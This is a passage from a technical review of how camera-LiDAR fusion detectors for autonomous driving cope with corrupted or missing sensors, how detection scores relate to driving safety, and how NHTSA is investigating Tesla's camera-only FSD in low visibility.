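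This is the most encouraging defence result described here, but it depends on having three inputs, so that two clean ones can outvote a corrupted one. The three inputs in the test weren't fully independent, because the image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras. A patch on a real car could corrupt both, letting them outvote the LiDAR. The defence also cannot leave out two inputs at once, as it would need to against an object designed to fool both the camera and the LiDAR.

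## Training and repairing fusion models for bad sensor data

Most of the fusion models tested were trained only on uncorrupted data, so better training might remove part of their weakness. Engineers can also redesign the model, attach a repair module to a finished detector, or take image features from a much larger network. All of these methods raise scores on corrupted data. Fewer of them produce a fusion model that does better than one using the uncorrupted sensor alone, and some of the largest gains come from models trained on the same corruptions used to test them.

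### Training on the expected corruption

The simplest remedy is corruption augmentation, which changes only the training data and so doesn't slow the finished model. For each training sample, the software picks a corruption and a severity at random, applies the corruption to the images or the point cloud, and leaves the correct bounding boxes unchanged.

General augmentation often brings small gains. In Hao and colleagues' map-construction tests, it raised the share of accuracy kept by only one or two points. Training on the exact fault can help far more. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* reports results with LiDAR restricted to the front 120°, for models trained on the full view and models trained on restricted views. BEVFusion here refers to Liang and colleagues' model, and the scores are mAP.

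| | Trained on 360° | Trained on restricted views |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| MetaBEV | 23.3 | 42.7 |
| Decouple and Recouple | 29.6 | 45.2 |

DETR3D scores 34.9 with clean cameras alone, so all three fusion models fail the second test after ordinary training and pass it after training on the fault. The choice of architecture also matters less after training on the fault, because the gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 8.6 points to 3.7. A manufacturer whose cars have only a forward-facing LiDAR should train on that view. The effect on clean accuracy is unknown, because the paper lists identical clean scores for both kinds of training, which were probably not measured again.

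### Modality dropout

Modality dropout, also called masked training, hides a whole sensor at random. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a sample with its images, point cloud and correct boxes.
2. With probability 1/3 replace the LiDAR data with zeros, with probability 1/3 replace the images with zeros, and otherwise keep both.
3. Run the model and compare its output with all the correct boxes, including those that only the hidden sensor could see well.
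4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the error.

A tiny model shows what this does. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each supply the number 1, the correct answer is 1, and the model computes $ac + bl$ from the camera value $c$ and the LiDAR value $l$. A hidden sensor supplies 0. The average loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big]$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, so $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$ is already a perfect solution, although it fails without LiDAR. With all three terms, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves $a$ from 0.1 to 0.16 and $b$ from 0.9 to 0.907. Training therefore strengthens the camera's contribution about nine times as fast as LiDAR's. Kim and Ghosh found that clean training lacks this pressure towards balance.

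The loss is lowest at $a=b=2/3$, where the answer is a third too low when a sensor is missing and a third too high when both work. Hiding each sensor only 15% of the time reduces the error with both working to about 10% but raises the error with one missing to 45%. A real network can avoid much of this trade-off if it detects that a sensor is missing and changes its weights.

Essl and colleagues applied the idea to a trained BEVFusion. They kept its sensor networks frozen and retrained the later layers for three epochs, showing the model each sample once with both sensors, once with LiDAR only and once with cameras only. When one sensor is missing, the model skips fusion and passes the other sensor's features straight on. The last row of the table gives Kumar and colleagues' scores for BEVFusion's single-sensor versions.

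| mAP | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion (with this training) | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| Single-sensor BEVFusion | – | 64.7 | 35.6 |

The retrained model performs almost as well as a purpose-built LiDAR detector when it has no camera data, but far worse than a camera detector when it has no LiDAR data. The frozen camera network probably limits camera-only performance, since it was trained in a model that relied on LiDAR. UniBEV, which builds its camera and LiDAR grids in the same way, performs much better than the retrained model on cameras alone but worse with both sensors. On clean data, retraining lowered NDS from 70.3 to 69.7 but raised mAP slightly.

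### Experts and a router

A model trained with modality dropout still uses the same layers in every situation. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead presents MoME, a detector with three decoders. One reads only camera features, one reads only LiDAR features, and one reads both.

Each object query has a reference point in 3D space. MoME projects that point into the image and onto the LiDAR's bird's-eye-view grid, and a small router network takes as input the features in a window around each projection. The router gives each decoder a probability, and the query goes to the decoder with the highest one. The query for a car hidden by mud on the camera lens can therefore go to the LiDAR decoder, while the query for the car beside it goes to the joint decoder. Because each query passes through only one decoder,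 decoding takes little more computation than in an ordinary model.

Park and colleagues first train the decoders on clean data, then freeze them and train the router with the one-third dropout scheme described above. The router is trained to choose the camera decoder when LiDAR is missing, the LiDAR decoder when the images are missing, and the joint decoder otherwise.

This works well for missing sensors. In the rerun reported in *Repair Before You Fuse*, MoME scores 71.2 mAP on clean data and 42.4 without LiDAR, slightly above the 40.6 of the camera-only version of CMT, a closely related design. Without cameras it scores 63.2, which beats CenterPoint but not the LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion (64.7), so how well it handles missing cameras depends on the baseline.

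Corrupted data cause more trouble than missing data. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* reports that MoME scores only 44.6 mAP on very dark images, while plain BEVFusion scores 58.8. The LiDAR data were perfect in that test, so MoME would probably have scored far higher if it had sent every query to its LiDAR decoder. The router was trained only with clean or missing sensor data, which may explain the low score. An engineer could check this by counting how many queries go to each decoder as the images darken.

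MoME appears to do even worse under crosstalk, in which the LiDAR picks up another scanner's pulses. It scores 10.8 at moderate severity, while BEVFusion averages 67.3 over all severities. But MoME loses only about one point when every LiDAR coordinate is noisy, so its low crosstalk score could also come from a software error.

MoME scores 69.5 on the test that removes LiDAR points from objects, one of its most impressive results, but this may not be comparable with older scores such as TransFusion's 34.6. Park and colleagues also list 63.2 for Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion, close to that model's score with 60% of all LiDAR points randomly deleted. The newer runs may have removed only some of the points on every object, whereas Yu and colleagues deleted all the points on half of the objects.

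### Separating shared from sensor-specific features

Decouple and Recouple also has three experts, but its training includes no corrupted or missing data. It relies on the idea that cameras and LiDAR carry some of the same information, such as an object's class and position, and rarely lose it in the same places.

The model first passes both BEV grids through one shared network. A similarity loss pulls the two outputs together:

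$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\|F_{ic} - F_{il}\|^2}{N}$$

Here $F_{ic}$ and $F_{il}$ are the shared features computed from camera and LiDAR data, and $N$ is the number of values in each. Separate networks extract the features specific to each sensor, and a second loss discourages overlap between these and the shared features. A network that outputs only zeros would satisfy both losses. In the ablation, the model trained with only these two losses kept an average of 74.2% of its mAP under corruption, compared with 77.4% for BEVFusion. Adding a temporary detection head, which forces the shared features to locate objects, raised the average to 78.2%.

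The model then improves each sensor's own features with the shared ones and with the other sensor's features, and passes the results to a camera expert, a LiDAR expert and a joint expert. A router sets the weights of their outputs, which add up to 1:

$$F_{\text{out}} = W_cF_c + W_lF_l + W_fF_f$$

Unlike MoME's router, this one can use some of each expert when it is unsure.

The redesign does not reduce accuracy on clean data, and it lowers speed only from 4.0 to 3.9 frames a second, although computation grows from 115 to 140 billion operations per frame. It also helps when both sensors are bad, beating BEVFusion by 5.0 mAP in heavy fog but by only 2.0 in heavy snow and strong motion blur. Where fog hides the same region from both sensors, the model has no shared information left to recover, and the paper's failure examples include such regions.

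### Weights based on estimated uncertainty

MambaFusion, by Narayanan and colleagues, computes new weights for every square of the BEV grid. A small network sets a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 from the features and from indicators such as LiDAR point density, distance and agreement between cameras. Other small networks estimate a variance for each sensor. Leaving out a tiny constant, the fused feature is

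$$Q = \frac{g\,Q_C/\sigma_C^2 + (1-g)\,Q_L/\sigma_L^2}{g/\sigma_C^2 + (1-g)/\sigma_L^2}$$

With $g=0.5$, this is the best weighted average from the distance example. In that example, raising the camera's variance from 4 to 40 would raise the LiDAR's weight from 0.8 to about 0.98.

The formula protects the model only if the variances reflect the actual errors. MambaFusion's extra training loss just keeps the variances near 1, so the model has to learn accurate variances from the detection loss. Nothing directly compares an estimated variance with the actual error. The published ablations add or remove other parts of the model but not the gate, and they measure accuracy on clean data. The model's 68.5 mAP on nuScenes-C is high, but it is unclear how much of that comes from adaptive weighting.

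Its results vary with the type of corruption. Image noise barely lowers its score (from 74.9 to 74.6), but Gaussian noise in the LiDAR data lowers it to 62.5. In snow it scores 65.2, below the older RoboFusion's 67.1. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the snow result to damage in both sensors. Point density may also cause errors in the gate, since snowflakes add false points and can make a bad region look well measured.

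Trained with modality dropout at a rate of 0.15, MambaFusion scores about 50 mAP without LiDAR and about 64 without cameras. The score without LiDAR is the best among these methods. However, BEVFusion's 2022 LiDAR backbone reaches 64.7 on its own, and a LiDAR-only version of MambaFusion would probably score higher, so MambaFusion may well fail the second test when it loses its cameras.

### Repairing features in a frozen detector

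Retraining a detector means validating it again, which is expensive for a car already in production. Several 2026 methods therefore freeze the detector and train only a small added module.

*Repair Before You Fuse* inserts its module just before fusion. On the camera side, a small network $R$ looks at the image features $C$ and proposes a correction:

$$C' = C + \gamma\,R(C)$$

The scale $\gamma$ starts at zero, so at first the detector behaves as before. Training then changes $\gamma$ and $R$ to reduce the detection error. For LiDAR, the module computes several alternative versions of the features and adds a weighted mix of their differences from the original. The module doesn't need information about which corruption is present.

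Added to Focals Conv, it raises the average over 20 KITTI-C corruptions from 73.7 to 77.0 AP, while clean accuracy stays at about 86. Running time grows from 43.5 to 47.0 milliseconds. The largest gains come in bad weather, where both sensors are corrupted:

| AP, cars | Snow | Rain | Fog | Gaussian image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv | 34.6 | 42.0 | 45.1 | 81.4 |
| Focals Conv with repair | 54.7 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 81.7 |
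| PV-RCNN (LiDAR only) | 52.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 84.4 |

The repaired fusion model beats the LiDAR-only model in snow and rain. It still does worse in fog, where it trails by 19 points, and with noisy images. Its training data included twelve kinds of simulated image corruption at the three mildest severities, along with corrupted LiDAR data, so the test conditions at least partly overlapped with the training data.

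Adding the repair module to MoME raises the score with a restricted LiDAR view from 48.2 to 50.5 mAP. With no LiDAR data, the module has nothing to repair, and the score falls slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1. The module also lowers MoME's score on clean data by half a point.

### Repairing features after fusion

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* adds a module between fusion and the detection head. The module first rescales each feature channel to undo overall shifts, such as those caused by darkness. It then estimates how reliable each grid square is and adds a learned correction, mainly where reliability is low.

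The reliability estimate learns from a simple target. If a square contains $D_{\text{clean}}$ LiDAR points in the good recording and $D_{\text{corr}}$ in the corrupted one, the target is

$$T = \min\left(1,\ \frac{D_{\text{corr}}}{D_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

A square that has lost three quarters of its points gets a target of 0.25. But a square full of false points gets 1, and so does one whose points have all moved slightly. The module therefore learns to recognise missing LiDAR points but not false or displaced ones.

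In training, 49% of samples were clean, 42% had one corrupted sensor and 9% had two. The module trained on the same eight corruption types used in the main test. At the highest severity of each, it raised BEVFusion's average from 51.5 to 53.9 mAP. It also slightly improved the score on clean data and increased running time by 8%. The largest gain, from 12.1 to 17.5, came when most of the LiDAR's beams were removed. Among the camera corruptions, the score rose most on very dark images, from 58.8 to 63.2. But that score and the 63.8 with all cameras off are below the 64.7 of BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version.

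The gain in the simulated fog of nuScenes-C is much larger, from 54.1 to 67.9, but it needs confirmation because the 54.1 comes from results published in 2023, not from a new run of the same detector in the same test.

A small test also ran this module on a real car with one camera and a 32-beam LiDAR. Across 200 frames, it raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night, with no further training. This evidence is modest, but the night frames were recorded in real darkness.

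### Filling gaps from earlier frames

When both sensors drop out, a fusion model can only draw on recent frames. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) stores each sensor's features from the last six frames. If a sensor's data are missing, a small network predicts how its features have changed since the last frame and adds that change to the stored features. A second network estimates the variance of the prediction, and a fusion step gives uncertain regions less weight. Unlike MambaFusion, ModalPatch compares the estimated variance with the actual prediction error during training.

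The module has no effect when both sensors work, so it does not reduce accuracy on clean data. Li and colleagues tested it by dropping each sensor independently in 10%, 30% or 50% of frames. At the 30% rate, both sensors are missing in 9% of frames, and at the 50% rate, in 25%. The table gives mAP before and after adding the module.

| | No drops | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
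| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 62.9 → 68.7 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

CMT's gains look too large. After masked training, CMT scores about 62 without cameras and 38 without LiDAR. If mAP behaved like an average over frames, CMT should score about $(70+62+38+0)/4 \approx 42$ at a 50% drop rate, far above the 27 listed. The same estimate for UniBEV gives 39, near its measured 35.5. The CMT in this test therefore probably couldn't use its cameras alone, and part of its 17-point gain may only restore an ability it could have gained through training. UniBEV's gain of nearly 11 points is better evidence, and its repaired score of 46.3 is higher than it could reach if it detected nothing when both sensors were out.

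Random drops also produce short gaps. At a 50% drop rate, a sensor is missing for two frames at a time on average, so ModalPatch's memory usually still contains real data. After a longer failure, it would contain only predictions built on earlier predictions, so ModalPatch is better suited to intermittent faults, such as a loose connector, than to permanent ones, such as a dead LiDAR.

### Features from a visual foundation model

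RoboFusion (2024) used the Segment Anything Model (SAM) as the image network of a fusion detector. SAM is a visual foundation model, meaning a large image network trained on a very broad collection of pictures, and the hope was that its general features would still work in bad weather. RoboFusion's successor is RoboDistill, the detector with matched single-sensor versions.

Song and colleagues adapted SAM to driving by corrupting driving images, hiding 75% of each image and training the network to reconstruct the clean original. RoboDistill then combines the resulting features with LiDAR depth. It uses a wavelet transform to split them into coarse structure and fine detail, and attention to suppress detail that looks like noise.

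The last step is distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions. The image branch is the teacher and the LiDAR branch is the student. For each object the teacher gives class scores $T$ and the student gives scores $S$, and training minimises

$$\alpha\,w\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(T/\tau)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(S/\tau)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(S, y)$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the second how far they are from the correct class $y$. Dividing by the temperature $\tau=4$ softens the probabilities, so the student also learns that a van is more like a truck than like a pedestrian. The weight $w$ falls to zero when the teacher is completely uncertain which class is right. Adding distillation raised mAP in simulated snow on nuScenes-C from 67.2 to 69.0.

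Distillation may also make a LiDAR branch repeat the camera's mistakes, because it trains the branch to agree with the camera. The earlier calculation showed how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a second sensor. Counting the objects that both branches miss, before and after distillation, would show whether shared errors increase.

Most of RoboDistill's robustness on KITTI-C comes from this pretraining on the benchmark's own corruptions:

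| AP, cars | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv (starting point) | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 |
| RoboDistill with ordinary SAM, fine-tuned | 58.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| RoboDistill with SAM pretrained on corruptions | 85.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| PV-RCNN (LiDAR only) | 52.4 | 51.6 | 79.5 |

With ordinary SAM, fusion beats LiDAR alone in snow and rain but not in fog, just as it did with the repair module. Fusion does better in fog only after training on simulated fog. The foundation model helps, but these results don't show that it prepares a car for weather missing from the training data.

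The full RoboDistill requires a lot of computation and runs at 3.0 frames a second on nuScenes, compared with 10.8 for the starting detector. A smaller version built on MobileSAM reaches 5.8 frames a second and loses less than half a point of mAP on clean data.

### The scores side by side

Scores in the next table are comparable only within a group, because the groups use different corruptions or severities. All scores are mAP, except those for KITTI-C, which are AP for cars. The RoboDistill averages cover the same corruptions as the other averages in their groups. The last column gives scores on clean data for single-sensor versions of the same detector, where they exist.

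| | Clean | Corrupted | No LiDAR | Single-sensor versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes-C, all severities** | | | | |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 61.4 | 0.2 | 64.7 LiDAR, 35.6 camera |
| RoboFusion | 69.9 | 63.9 | – | – |
| RoboDistill | 70.5 | 66.0 | – | 65.1 LiDAR, 53.3 camera |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 68.5 | 50.4 | – |
| **nuScenes-C, severity 2** | | | | |
| MoME | 71.2 | 62.2 | 42.4 | – |
| MoME with repair before fusion | 70.7 | 63.2 | 42.1 | – |
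| **Decouple and Recouple's benchmark** | | | | |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 53.0 | – | 64.7 LiDAR, 35.6 camera |
| Decouple and Recouple | 69.5 | 56.8 | – | – |
| **Eight corruptions, highest severity** | | | | |
| CMT | 70.1 | 55.3 | – | 40.6 camera |
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 51.5 | – | 64.7 LiDAR, 35.6 camera |
| BEVFusion with repair after fusion | 69.5 | 53.9 | – | – |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 51.7 | – | – |
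| UniBEV with repair after fusion | 65.3 | 55.1 | – | – |
| **KITTI-C, 20 corruptions** | | | | |
| Focals Conv | 85.9 | 73.7 | – | – |
| Focals Conv with repair before fusion | 86.0 | 77.0 | – | – |
| RoboFusion | 88.0 | 81.7 | – | – |
| RoboDistill | 88.1 | 83.5 | – | – |

MambaFusion has the best average score on nuScenes-C, and Narayanan and colleagues don't mention training it on corrupted data. However, it reads eight frames at a time, and their listed inference settings include merging detections from mirrored inputs, which may raise its scores further.

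Averaged across the eight severe corruptions, an unmodified CMT still scores highest, just ahead of the repaired UniBEV. CMT's standard recipe includes masked training, so someone choosing a new detector may gain more from that training than from adding a repair module to a detector trained without it.

The last column is mostly empty, which is the biggest gap in this research. RoboDistill is the only recent method here with its own camera-only and LiDAR-only scores under corruption, so it provides the best available evidence for cases where both sensors are bad. In simulated snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, the fused version beats the LiDAR-only version by 3.6 to 4.7 mAP, compared with 5.4 on clean data, so most of the benefit of the cameras remains. But simulated snow lowers the LiDAR-only score by less than 0.1 points, so this is weak evidence for snow that severely impairs a LiDAR.

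## From detection scores to safe driving

In simulated bad weather, RoboDistill scores about 4 mAP higher with cameras and LiDAR than with LiDAR alone, but this difference doesn't measure how many crashes the cameras would prevent. A detector only reports objects. A tracker then links these detections from frame to frame, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed. The effect of a missed object therefore depends on where it is, how long the detector misses it, and how the tracker and planner respond.

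### Which errors lead to a crash

Many missed objects do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives the example of a missed car ahead that is moving faster than the car behind it. mAP counts that miss the same as missing a stationary car in the lane.

Failing to detect an obstacle can matter more when the obstacle is farther away. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) considers a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 14 m/s (50 km/h). If the planner limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, the car needs about 30 metres to stop. It will hit an obstacle 20 or 25 metres away whether or not it detects the obstacle, so a missed detection matters most at 30 metres. If the planner allows 6 m/s², the car can stop in about 20 metres, and the critical distance is shorter.

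The length of a run of missed detections often matters more than the overall miss rate. In a worked example in *The missing link* (2021), a car brakes for a stopped vehicle while its detector runs at 10 frames a second. The tracker keeps track of the vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The car then stops braking, and five more frames without braking lead to a collision. A crash therefore takes at least 14 consecutive missed frames, or 1.4 seconds. A detector with 90% recall could cause the crash if its misses all came together, whereas the tracker would never lose the vehicle if the detector missed every second frame, even though recall would be only 50%.

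If two corruptions lower mAP equally, one can therefore still be more dangerous than the other. Random noise tends to cause scattered misses, whereas mud on a lens can hide the same pedestrian in frame after frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this with simulations in which the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection did.

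Some systems tolerate only much shorter gaps. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A better memory in the tracker might have prevented some of these crashes without any change to the sensors.

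False objects, by contrast, can make a car brake for no reason. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false object that a tracker kept reporting about 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. At 8 m/s, the car would have needed to brake at only 0.2 to 1.6 m/s² to avoid it, which is gentle. Sudden braking for a false object is most dangerous when another vehicle is following too closely to react.

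### How well detection scores predict driving

Detection scores are still a useful guide for comparing whole detectors. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 LiDAR detectors into the same driving system and drove each one around 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. They correlated each detector's detection scores with its collisions and its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.

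| Correlation with | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. Measuring how far detection errors shifted the planned path worked less well, although *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) had argued for judging detectors by their effect on the planner. (Schreier and colleagues used simpler measures of that effect than the earlier paper did.)

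These correlations provide little evidence about sensor faults. All 16 detectors had good LiDAR data, and half were copies saved midway through training, so the study mostly compares weaker detectors with stronger ones. A dead sensor changes which objects a detector misses as well as how many, and NDS can hide this, as it did in the earlier tests with a restricted LiDAR view. The study also used only one planner, and another might handle the same errors better or worse.

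### Driving with a degraded sensor

Few studies have compared how fusion and camera-only models drive with a degraded sensor. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using the same 36 routes. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the model steered the simulated car and its errors affected the situations it faced next. Each fault lasted for the whole route.

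The paper compares five models that use the same sensor networks. TransFuser, a driving model unrelated to the detector TransFusion, combines camera and LiDAR features through attention. VG-SAF, the paper's own model, estimates how reliable each part of the camera and LiDAR data is and reduces the influence of the unreliable parts. The table gives driving scores out of 100.

| | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
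|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With a corrupted camera, TransFuser scores 14 points more than the camera-only model, so a working LiDAR helps it drive. Equal-weight fusion scores slightly less than the camera-only model, but the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The corrupted camera may not be the cause of that gap, since *TransFuser* (2022) found that two simple fusion designs drove worse than a camera-only model on these routes even with clean data.

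The table has no scores for models that use only the clean sensor, so it can't be used to apply Yu and colleagues' second test. Tao and colleagues also trained VG-SAF on the same 13 types of fault they tested it on, though with different random settings. This gave it an advantage that may partly explain its lead over TransFuser.

Other comparisons of planners are less controlled. *WZPlanner* (2026) tested four driving models that differ in much more than their sensors. The tests used simulated roadworks by day, in fog at dusk and in storms at night. A camera-LiDAR model had the best driving score, but SimLingo, which uses only cameras, completed the most routes successfully. On clean recordings, *Driving on Registers* (2026) found that its camera-only planner was competitive with planners that also use LiDAR.

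Camera-only planners are more vulnerable to image damage that hides a hazard than to similar damage elsewhere in the image. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, took 691 nuScenes scenes with a road user in the car's path and added glare or dirt to the images. In one version the damage covered the hazard, and in the other it covered an equally large area elsewhere at the same height in the image. The plans changed when the hazard was covered but not when the damage was elsewhere. A benchmark that blurs whole images can't separate the effect of hiding a hazard from the effect of damaging the rest of the image.

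Of the three planners, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or sped up when the hazard was no longer visible, and AutoVLA's plans led to more collisions. Qwen-Drive slowed down but had more collisions in simulated fog. Guo and Song checked each plan against the hazard's movements in a recorded scene, so the planners could not correct their plans later. They also did not test a fusion model. LiDAR would probably still detect a pedestrian hidden by glare, but the planner would have to act on LiDAR points that the camera image didn't support.

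### Noticing a bad sensor in time

A car can protect itself while driving by estimating how reliable each sensor is, switching to a model that uses only the working sensors, and slowing down or stopping. VG-SAF estimates reliability inside the fusion model. When Tao and colleagues cut off the camera signal, the model's estimate of the camera's unreliability rose to 37.5 times its normal level, and when they cut off the LiDAR signal, the LiDAR estimate rose to 57.9 times normal. But a shift in the image's colours raised the camera estimate to only 1.1 times normal.

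A high estimate doesn't guarantee a strong response. VG-SAF splits its weighting between the camera and LiDAR, about half each on clean data. Losing the LiDAR reduced its weight by 0.47, but losing the camera reduced the camera's weight by only 0.11. A separate gate also weakens the damaged features, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs an external health signal or a fallback to handle a complete outage.

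Guo and Song's method, TRF, checks images before they reach the planner. It compares each small block of the image with the last clean frame and flags blocks that have become saturated or lost most of their texture. If the flagged area covers up to a quarter of the image, TRF fills it in from the clean frame. Otherwise it replaces the whole image. TRF reduced collisions in the conditions that harmed each planner, with no significant increase on clean images.

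But TRF gives the planner out-of-date information. In the tests with lasting damage, the clean frame was two seconds old, and a car travelling at 14 m/s covers 28 metres in that time. The frame would be older after a longer blockage. The method could give a car time to slow down, but it can't detect a pedestrian who steps out after the lens is covered.

Switching models is straightforward when a sensor is plainly dead, and the earlier detection results favour it. But cameras and LiDAR aren't interchangeable for driving. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the LiDAR-only model often ran red lights because it couldn't detect them. A car might therefore continue slowly on its cameras if it loses its LiDAR, but should usually stop as soon as it safely can if it loses all its cameras.

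Slowing down helps because it shortens the stopping distance. If the car can detect obstacles up to a distance $R$, takes time $t$ to react and brakes at $a$, its speed $v$ is safe for a stationary obstacle when

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R$$

If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within a detection range of 50 metres from about 18 m/s (65 km/h). If fog cuts the range to 20 metres, the safe speed falls to about 11 m/s (39 km/h). A car that takes an extra second to detect the fog travels another 18 metres at the old speed, which is nearly its entire reduced range.

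A monitor that reacts faster will usually raise more false alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a monitor that predicts collisions from a planner's internal features. One of the paper's measures is the share of collisions caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At two checks a second, that rate would produce 720 false alarms in an hour of normal driving, although many would come in clusters. The monitor was also worse at predicting collisions with objects the planner had missed, which are the collisions a bad sensor is most likely to cause.

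Some driving models write explanations for their plans. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model in 1,996 scenarios with added noise, fog or extreme lighting. They suggest monitoring the explanations and treating inconsistent ones as a warning that the plan may be unsafe.

### The camera-only dispute

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras. Waymo uses cameras, LiDAR and radar in its robotaxis, and its chief executive argued in August 2026 that camera-only systems cannot support full autonomy.

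Tesla argues that more sensors can make a car less safe. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article from 试驾备忘录 (2026), Elon Musk's view is that disagreement between sensors confuses the system, which is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. The article adds that Tesla developed a high-resolution radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it because it made the overall signal noisier.

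Tesla and Musk have also made strong claims about what cameras can do. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, quotes Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post saying that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. FSD, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road.

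The concern about conflicting sensors is well founded, since several fusion models in the earlier tests did worse than a single clean sensor. But this is an argument against poor fusion, because a model that weights its sensors correctly loses nothing by having another one. Removing the second sensor ends the disagreement but doesn't make the first more accurate. In the real night recordings described earlier, CRN, which combines camera and radar, lost less of its accuracy than a camera-only detector.

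Whether cameras are enough also depends on who takes over when they fail. FSD can hand control back to a driver if it gives enough warning, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to keep driving or stop safely with the sensors it has left. Neither good results nor crashes in a supervised camera-only car can therefore settle Waymo's claim about full autonomy. Cameras could also be enough for a robotaxi that doesn't operate in dense fog, though the service would be available less often.

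### What the NHTSA investigation can show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six incidents that may be related.

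The suspected defect is in the FSD software that is supposed to notice when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver, not in the absence of radar itself. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes with late or missing warnings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

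Tesla started work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Outsiders may find this claim hard to check, because Tesla asked the agency to keep material from its presentation on the technique confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

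In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how often it is right or wrong. These are the figures that matter most for run-time protection. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. The deadline for a reply was 12 August.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) presents this request as aimed at Tesla's decision to remove radar, but the agency wrote that the document appears relevant to changes in the warning software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's title alone isn't evidence that radar would have prevented the crashes.

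Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, because the total doesn't show how far the cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for separate figures for fog or glare and clear weather.

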